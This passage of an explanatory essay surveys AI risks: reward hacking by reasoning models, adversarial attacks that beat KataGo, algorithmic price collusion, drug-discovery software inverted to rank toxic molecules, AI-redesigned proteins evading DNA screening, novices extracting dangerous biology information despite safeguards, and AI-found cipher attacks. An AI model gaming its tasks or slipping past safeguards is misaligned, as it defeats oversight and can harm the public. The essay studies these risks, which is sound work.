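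Every model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Developers have since replaced these models, but the comparison between training methods may stay relevant for longer. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version before it. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

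Some of that increase reflects greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to cheat, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a complicated task to do so. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its task, or letting it give up, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

AlphaZero's training also rewarded only the score. This does little harm in chess, because the rules fully define winning and winning is exactly what the developers want. By contrast, a program that checks only the format of a summary can give a high score to bad work, and a model with enough general ability can discover this.

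### Superhuman Go programs with hidden weaknesses

Even at Go, a program with superhuman skill can have surprising weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and search much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. Like any other player, these programs could only place stones or pass, but they could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies.

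The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. Even without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

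The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version and found a more fundamental weakness. The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

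The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from records of its games. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. The first alternative was to train the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The second was to replace KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. The table shows how well ring attacks worked when the attacker was trained against each defence. The May 2023 result is from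 Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

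The defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for and made new attacks require more resources. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. But no defence stopped every new attack. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the number of kinds of ring fight is combinatorially large, so an attacker has many variants to find.

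Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. A program that plays only against opponents with its own strengths and blind spots is unlikely to discover those blind spots.

These results cover Go up to 2024, and Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, the results show that a system that typically outperforms the best humans can still fail badly in the worst case. Wang and colleagues note that a similar failure could be disastrous in automated financial trading or self-driving vehicles. The harm would come from people relying on a narrow system after someone else has found its weakness.

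Despite this brittleness, people could not count on finding a flaw that would let them defeat a hostile narrow system. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. Their search required a lot of computing power and a copy of the network to practise against.

### Programs that learn to set prices

A pricing program can be much simpler than AlphaZero and still have more effect on the world. Companies already use such programs widely. In a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices.

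The main worry is algorithmic collusion, in which separate pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the concept to about 2015. It traces most of the later debate to a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). The pricing programs in that simulation have the same basic parts as AlphaZero.

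| | AlphaZero playing chess | Calvano and colleagues' pricing program |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | the position on the board | both firms' latest prices |
| Chooses from | legal moves | 15 prices |
| Reward | win, draw or loss | profit in each period |
| Trains against | itself | another program that is also learning |
| Effect of its output in real use | a piece moves | customers pay a different price |

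The pricing programs use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s* and price *a*. The entry estimates the total profit, present and future, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

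Here π is the profit the program has just made (π meant something else for AlphaZero). The last term is the best entry for the next situation, *s*′, multiplied by δ, which makes future profit count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If the old estimate is 5, the expression in square brackets equals 6 and α is 0.15, the new estimate is 5.15.

At first the program picks prices at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimate, it would never test its other estimates. The chance of a random price falls steadily over time. In the main experiment it was about two in three after 100,000 periods and about one in 50 after a million.

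The simulated market has two firms that sell similar products at the same cost. Each program remembers only the last price each firm charged. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations, so a program's whole strategy fits in a table of 3,375 numbers. The programs cannot communicate, and they begin with no information about the market and no instructions to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues compared the resulting profits with two benchmarks. The competitive profit, *πᴺ*, is what the firms earn when neither could do better in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly profit, *πᴹ*, is what they would earn if they set prices jointly to maximise their total profit. If the average profit after learning is *π̄*, the profit gain is

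Δ = (*π̄* − *πᴺ*) / (*πᴹ* − *πᴺ*)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits, it fell to 0.16, close to the 0.12 that the limited choice of prices alone could produce.

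### Threats or mistakes

Economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments makes it unprofitable for one firm to undercut the other. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled down and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price as well, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced price cut lost money overall. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

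Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this. They reproduced the high prices and the pattern of price war and recovery, then switched learning off and tested the finished strategies. They conclude that the retaliation deters only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. On their account, high prices last because the programs never try the price cuts that would be profitable. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' calculation that the programs lost only about 0.2 per cent on average by not giving the best possible reply to their rival.

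Other work shows that prices can rise without any threats. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines simpler software that estimates how sales respond to price and then picks the price that looks most profitable. This software can go wrong when it leaves competitors out of its estimates. If two sellers happen to raise their prices at the same time, neither loses many customers to the other. Each program may then estimate that price barely affects sales, and raise its price again.

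The prices a program sets also depend on the information it receives. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison between programs that learned only from their actual profits and programs that also learned what every other price would have earned. The better-informed programs arrived at competitive prices, while the others made statistical mistakes that kept prices high, so in this case a more capable learner would have done less harm.

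High prices in a simulation may not last in a real market, where competitors change. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews earlier studies, including one in which collusion broke down and competitive pricing returned when programs met opponents they had not trained with. KataGo's weakness may have a similar cause, since it also learned against a very limited range of opponents.

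Slow learning is another obstacle. With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. That would take about 19 months if each program changed its price once a minute, and more than 230 years at ten changes a day. However, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced programs learned to collude much sooner in the same kind of market, though only in some runs.

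*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* cites a 2024 experiment in which pricing programs built from language models also charged more than the competitive price. Most studies cover only two sellers, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which considers markets where different language models compete. Theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder to sustain among more sellers.

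### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Advanced pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. If at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as having adopted the software. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

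Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. A brand's decision to support the software should not depend on how well one local station is managed.

They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9 per cent on average. The increase depended on local competition. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. In areas with two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by about 38 per cent if both did. Average prices in those areas rose by 4 cents a litre, or about two euros for a 50-litre tank.

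A later version of the study revised some of these figures. It used four measures of behaviour and found an average margin increase of about 15 per cent, according to an article by two of the researchers, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The final version, which has the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), confirms that margins in areas with two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted the software.

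That pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Stations in fully automated areas also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. However, the researchers inferred which stations used the software and did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. They had no direct evidence that any company broke the law.

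Pricing software does not need exceptional intelligence to raise margins. Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in an area had adopted the software, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that this pace was consistent with that of collusion among people. The software's advantage is that it watches competitors constantly and always reacts quickly. A station that cuts its price gains extra customers until its competitors respond, so if they respond within minutes instead of a week, it gains almost nothing and has little reason to make the cut.

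### Harm without intent

A pricing program can harm people without having a plan to do so. Calvano and colleagues' programs store estimates of profit and have no representation of customers as people, competition law or overcharging. When a company lets such a program set its prices directly, as most users of petrol-pricing software do according to its developers, the program's output is the price customers pay. It can therefore cause harm without anyone carrying out a plan or misusing the output. A trading program's orders likewise take effect in the market as soon as it sends them.

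This kind of harm is hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. The company gets the higher profits it wants at its customers' expense, but it may not want or even know about collusion with its competitors. The harm is also limited in kind. A petrol-pricing program can overcharge many drivers, but it can only use its skill to change prices.

The absence of intent is a problem for the law. Clark and Ershov wrote that, as of 2023, a company that independently chose to use pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, because the law mainly targets communication between competitors. This changes if competitors share software that passes information between them. Tenants in the United States have alleged that RealPage helped landlords coordinate rents in this way, and by 2023 the company faced more than 20 lawsuits.

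Regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging any program that responds to a competitor's price cut in a way designed to keep prices high. This test would miss programs that overcharge because of a statistical mistake. Regulators could also check the prices themselves, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that an auditor who does not know a seller's true costs can mistake a price inflated by collusion for a competitive price from a seller with higher costs.

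## Models that design molecules and proteins

A program that designs molecules or proteins produces only a description, such as a diagram or a string of letters, whereas a pricing program affects customers as soon as it sets a price. People have to choose the design's purpose, make the molecule or protein in a laboratory and test whether it works. The best design programs propose candidates far faster than any chemist or biologist could. How much danger they add depends on whether design was the hard part of producing a harmful molecule or protein.

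### A drug-discovery program with its objective reversed

Drug-discovery software often pairs a generator, which proposes molecules, with models that predict each molecule's properties. A molecule scores higher if it seems likely to act on the disease and lower if it seems likely to be toxic. The generator uses these scores to propose better molecules, much as AlphaZero uses wins and losses to find better moves.

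In 2021, the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how someone could misuse this kind of software. The company's researchers later wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us". To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues changed one of their programs to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

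Within hours, the program listed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) gives the time as under six hours. The list included a known nerve agent, a few salt-sized grains of which can kill a person, and new molecules that the program rated as even more toxic.

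Nobody made or tested any of these 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity is only predicted. The known nerve agent in the results suggests that the scores tracked real toxicity to some extent, but it does not show how many of the new molecules would be as poisonous as predicted, or how many a chemist could make.

The program searched for whatever scored well, and the people running it chose the scoring rule. It did not malfunction, and it had no tendency towards harm that training could have removed. A real attack made this way would be a clear case of misuse.

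Critics doubted that the experiment had revealed much danger. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an unreasonable spectre, given how many such agents already exist. Someone who wants a chemical weapon already has designs to choose from, so more designs would be of little use. Urbina and colleagues were more worried about synthesis. Many companies make molecules to order, and the researchers saw few if any checks that would stop a customer from ordering a new and extremely toxic one. On that view, the list matters because suppliers are less likely to recognise unfamiliar molecules. These points can both be true, since new designs would add little for someone who could already make a known agent but more for someone whom controls on known agents would otherwise stop.

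Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers later briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They also recommended better ethical training for scientists, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and controlled access to models, with code and data available only on request. Some developers now restrict access similarly. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* announced in September 2026 that the company would offer its life-science model only to eligible organisations in a "trusted-access program".

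### Designs that work in the laboratory

Later experiments did test designs from AI models. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 candidate genomes, 16 produced working viruses. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. The result showed that a model can write a complete working genome, but the genome was very small, a well-studied natural virus served as a template, and experts chose and tested the candidates.

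Most work on biological design concerns single proteins. A common goal is a binder, a small protein that attaches to a particular larger one, because many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Designing binders used to require a specialist who knew which programs to use and how to combine them. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Claude models did this work as agents. Given a set of target proteins, Claude chose, installed and ran existing design programs, then picked the candidates. Two outside companies made and measured the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27 per cent) bound their targets, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

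In Anthropic's study, the specialised programs still did the designing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reported that general-purpose models designed protein structures and sequences themselves through reasoning and code, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

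A protein that binds to its target may still be useless as a medicine, and binding alone does not make a protein dangerous. General models change the risk because they can now supply some of the expertise that users once needed to get much out of narrow programs such as AlphaFold. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model, tested in 2026 with its biological content filters switched off, excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. If general models can rebuild such tools from their published descriptions, developers gain less safety by withholding the originals.

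A protein designed on a computer is only a sequence until someone makes it, usually by ordering DNA that encodes it. Many companies that sell DNA run screening software, which compares each order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in Science that this software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. It warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the tools caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. Screening can therefore keep up with new design tools to some extent, but only if its makers keep testing it against them, and it can't stop orders placed with suppliers that don't screen.

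AI has also begun to take part in laboratory work. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run with Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory's machines carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Few people have such a laboratory, and everyone else still has to do the bench work by hand.

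### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with bench work. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77, chosen at random, had access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions.

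Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks were a proxy for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

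The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. No single task showed a statistically significant difference. Cell growing came closest, with 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeding and 55.3 per cent of the group without.

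Other results suggested a smaller benefit. Participants with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so access could also lower the chance of success. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

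Records of what participants asked help explain why the models did not do more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a novice had no way to spot the mistakes. Two in five people in the group with models never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques.

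The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the low success rates observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time.

The setting was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project, but they had to stop after eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The models date from the middle of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for newer models or for models connected to automated laboratories.

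*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of written, biosecurity-related problems in computer-based biology, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which experts' scores were available. Nearly 90 per cent of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from them despite the safeguards.

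The two studies used different tasks and models, so the gap between fourfold and 1.4-fold cannot be attributed solely to laboratory work being harder. The gap is consistent with the mistakes that Hong and colleagues saw at the bench, since a model can supply most of the answer to a written problem but cannot carry out the physical steps of an experiment.

### What one perfect step is worth

If a harmful action requires a series of steps that succeed or fail independently, the chance *P* of completing it is the product of the chances of the steps. A superhuman design skill that made step *j* certain would raise that step's chance from *p*ⱼ to 1, which would multiply *P* by 1/*p*ⱼ.

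Suppose a project has five steps, whose chances of success are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The whole project then has a 0.036 chance of success, or about one in 28.

| Change | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | – |
| First step certain | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| Fourth step certain | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Fourth and fifth steps certain | 0.36 | 10 times |
| Chance of failure halved at every step | 0.29 | 8 times |

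If design is the first step, even a perfect design program barely raises the chance of success, because someone who can choose among known chemical agents is already likely to get past that step. This is a numerical version of von Csefalvay's objection. The same program makes success five times as likely if design is the fourth step. Designing a new protein to do a particular job was hard for people, so it may be more like the fourth step than the first, but only for a project that needs a new protein.

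The last row of the table shows that halving the chance of failure at every step helps more than perfecting the hardest step. A general language model that can help with everything, but is never better than a decent laboratory assistant, could therefore add more than a narrow superhuman program that does one thing. The help was much smaller than that in Hong and colleagues' trial. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by about 1.3, with wide uncertainty.

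Multiplying the success rates of each step can mislead, most often because the steps are not independent. Suppose half of the people who try a five-step project are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of success at each step, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. About 30 per cent of the group would complete the project, nearly all of them skilled. Multiplying the average chance at each step, which is 0.5, gives only about 3 per cent. Estimates made this way can therefore be far too low for the most capable people, who matter most for misuse.

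A new skill can also remove or change other steps in the chain. An automated laboratory might take over two hands-on steps at once, and dropping the third and fourth steps from the invented project raises its chance of success from 0.036 to 0.36. A design program can affect later steps too, because drug companies routinely prefer candidates that are easy to manufacture. Part of the benefit of a better design then comes from easier manufacturing, so 1/*p*ⱼ for the design step understates the total benefit.

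The skill may instead open another route, which analysts who have listed only the known routes will miss. If the original route succeeds with a chance of *P* and the new one independently succeeds with a chance of *Q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*). Adding a route with a one in ten chance to the invented project raises the total from 0.036 to about 0.13, although no step on the original route has become easier.

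### A person with savant software

Sotos argues that a malicious person with a narrow program is a nearer danger than a superintelligence. The argument starts from a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence designs a microbe to destroy humanity and tricks people into producing it. Sotos accepts that this could happen but asks why anyone would worry about it first, since malicious people already exist and could use specialised software for the design and their own laboratories and staff for the rest. Software with superhuman skill at biology must also arrive no later than a superintelligence, which would by definition have that skill.

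Sotos describes the design of a biological weapon as a search problem. A virus's genome can be written as one very long number, and nearly all such numbers are harmless or meaningless. Nobody could find a dangerous one by trying them all, so the size of the search is people's main protection. Software that predicts how biological molecules behave narrows the search, whether the user is looking for a treatment or a weapon. Sotos expects defenders to benefit less than attackers, because a microbe can spread before anyone develops a countermeasure and defenders have to prepare for many methods, while an attacker needs only one that works.

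To put a number on the danger, Sotos supposes that *N* people are able to end civilisation and that each has the same chance *P* of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation is still standing after *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median lifespan of civilisation, which he calls LD₅₀:

LD₅₀ = ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

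With 3,000 capable people and a *P* of one in a million, the median is 231 years. With 30,000 people it is 23 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than any one of these people shortens the median by 28 days in the first case and by less than seven hours in the second. Sotos concludes that a superintelligence matters less as more people become able to end civilisation.

The algebra is correct. When *P* is small, the formula is approximately 0.69/(*N* × *P*), so the result depends on the product of *N* and *P*, and nobody has measured either.

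Sotos roughly estimates *N* in two ways. About 180,000 people published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which would give a median lifespan of 3.8 years. If the obstacle is instead money, and the price is a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families could afford it, which would give 251 years. He calls this part of his essay speculative, and the two answers differ by a factor of 65.

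Neither count measures ability. Someone can publish five papers on wheat genetics without knowing how to start a pandemic, and a billionaire would still need scientists willing to help. Sotos also points out that nobody in the dispute over covid-19's origin argued that people were incapable of engineering such a virus. But that is weak evidence that they could, and covid-19 did not come close to ending civilisation. Nobody knows whether a microbe that could do so is possible, and Sotos says only that it can't be ruled out. If no such microbe is possible, or if nobody yet knows how to find one, *N* for biotechnology is zero today.

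Civilisation's survival so far is slight evidence against the highest estimate. With 180,000 capable people and a *P* of one in a million, the chance of surviving the 11 years from 2015 to 2026 would have been about 14 per cent. The evidence is weak partly because only survivors can do the calculation.

Sotos expects software to increase *N* by making biotechnology easier. Software adds a person to *N* only if it supplies every step that person was missing. In Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial, a fully equipped laboratory and the best language models then available did not measurably increase the number of novices who could finish three simplified tasks. The trial provides little evidence about experts, and no comparable trial has tested how much software helps people who already have the laboratory skills and lack only a design.

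The formula also treats people as interchangeable, though Sotos shows in an appendix that it can handle people with different chances by counting one person as three if they are three times as dangerous. In his example, if one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent chance each year instead of one in a million, the median would fall from 251 years to 4.2. A single determined and capable actor would then add more risk than everyone else combined, and the number of capable people would be a poor guide to the risk.

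The same is true of a superintelligence. Sotos considers one with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year and says it would be equivalent to 50,000 more people with the ability to do so. Adding it to his example of 3,000 people cuts the median from 231 years to about 13, which is a large change. His conclusion that a superintelligence is unimportant holds only if far more than 50,000 people already have the ability, and the number of capable people is the weakest figure in his argument.

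Independence is also doubtful. Large projects need teams, so a thousand scientists amount to fewer than a thousand separate threats, and a war or an extremist movement could make many people more dangerous at once. *N* and *P* would also change over decades. Better software might raise both, and better vaccines or screening might lower *P* for everybody.

An unskilled user working with a program can do worse than the program alone, which is another problem with Sotos's picture of a person and a savant program as one system that combines the strengths of both. Zhang found that language models working alone often scored higher than novices working with the same models, because the novices did not get the best out of the models. A skilled user may gain much more, and an unskilled user has less to get wrong when an agent runs the specialised programs itself, as Claude did with the protein designs.

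These objections don't affect the simpler half of Sotos's case. People who want to do harm exist now and can already use design software, while a superintelligence with the same aim does not exist. His advice to limit what the most dangerous effectors can do, whoever is using them, does not depend on the value of *N*. For example, a company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing whether a person or a machine designed it.

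## AI systems that break ciphers

Once a model has written down a new way of breaking a cipher, anyone with a big enough computer can run it, whereas a newly designed molecule still requires laboratory work. Finding such a method takes mathematical research, and in 2026 language models became good enough at this to find weaknesses that specialists had missed. But none of the results that companies had published by early December provided a practical way to break modern encryption.

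A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature shows who sent a message or released a piece of software. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Cryptographers measure the strength of both by the number of operations the best known attack requires, which they write as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, so an attack that needs 2⁵⁰ operations takes about a thousand times as much work as one that needs 2⁴⁰.

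### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use if anyone builds one large enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a future standard, and the scheme had survived two years of expert review.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that the designers started with a highly structured lattice and hid it with a transformation. Anyone who can work out the transformation can sign messages in the owner's name. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an extra symmetry of the lattice would make this much easier by letting an attacker search a lattice with about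 half as many dimensions, but they did not have such a symmetry for HAWK.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview worked together to find a cryptographic weakness, using mathematical software and published papers. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

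| Version of HAWK | Purpose | Cost of attack before | Cost of attack after | Time after, at a billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | practice target for researchers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | under 5 minutes |
| HAWK-512 | proposed for real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 10¹⁶ years |
| HAWK-1024 | proposed for real use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 10³⁸ years |

At a billion operations a second, the old attack on HAWK-256 would have taken about 585 years. The actual program takes longer than the table's estimate because each counted operation requires many processor instructions. The Hacker News reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The estimates for the two larger versions count single logic gates, and a real computer performs far more than a billion gate operations a second. But even a machine a million times faster than the one assumed in the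 table would need about ten billion years to break HAWK-512.

The attack lowered the exponents that measure HAWK's key strength by 28 to 41 per cent, so Anthropic's summary slightly overstates the result when it says key strength was cut in half. The size of the lattice problem the attacker must solve did roughly halve. HAWK's designers confirmed this and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

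The cryptographers closest to HAWK were impressed but did not think the model had done the hardest part. Van Gent told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, although an attack is easier to find once people know one exists.

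This evidence does not support calling the result "superhuman", and Anthropic claims only the level of top experts. For misuse, the operator's background matters more than whether the model surpassed the best specialists. Someone outside the field used the model to find a new attack in less than a week of computing, so the model supplied most of the expertise such an attack normally requires.

### An attack on seven rounds of AES

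The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version.

The attack assumes that the victim will encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of the attacker's choice under a single key. At a billion a second, that alone would take more than a quadrillion years. The attacker also stores intermediate results in a huge table and looks for matches. In earlier versions, the attacker had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity at one stage. The model devised a kind of fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but together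 with some other improvements it made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, which lowers the running time, written as a power of two, by only eight to ten in the exponent.

At first the model would not attempt the problem because it considered progress on AES impossible. It ended its early runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its type. The researcher replied that models tend to think this and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. After three more short prompts and about three days, it found the Möbius Bridge. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have concluded that the model could not do the task, so tests of dangerous capabilities can underestimate a model if testers stop prompting too early.

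Checking the attack took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Nobody can run the full attack. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's code recovers a complete key only from a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, and that the company estimated the work the full attack would take by measuring its parts.

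The HAWK attack was far easier to check because it produces a key that can be tested by trying to sign messages with it. The model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, was also far easier to check, since it runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that codebreaking suits AI unusually well because its goals are exact and feedback is immediate. That holds for attacks that need little enough computation to run in practice, which are also the ones that could do harm.

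### Cheaper attacks on old RSA keys

RSA has been in use for nearly half a century. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Multiplying 53 by 61 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes trial and error, and real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

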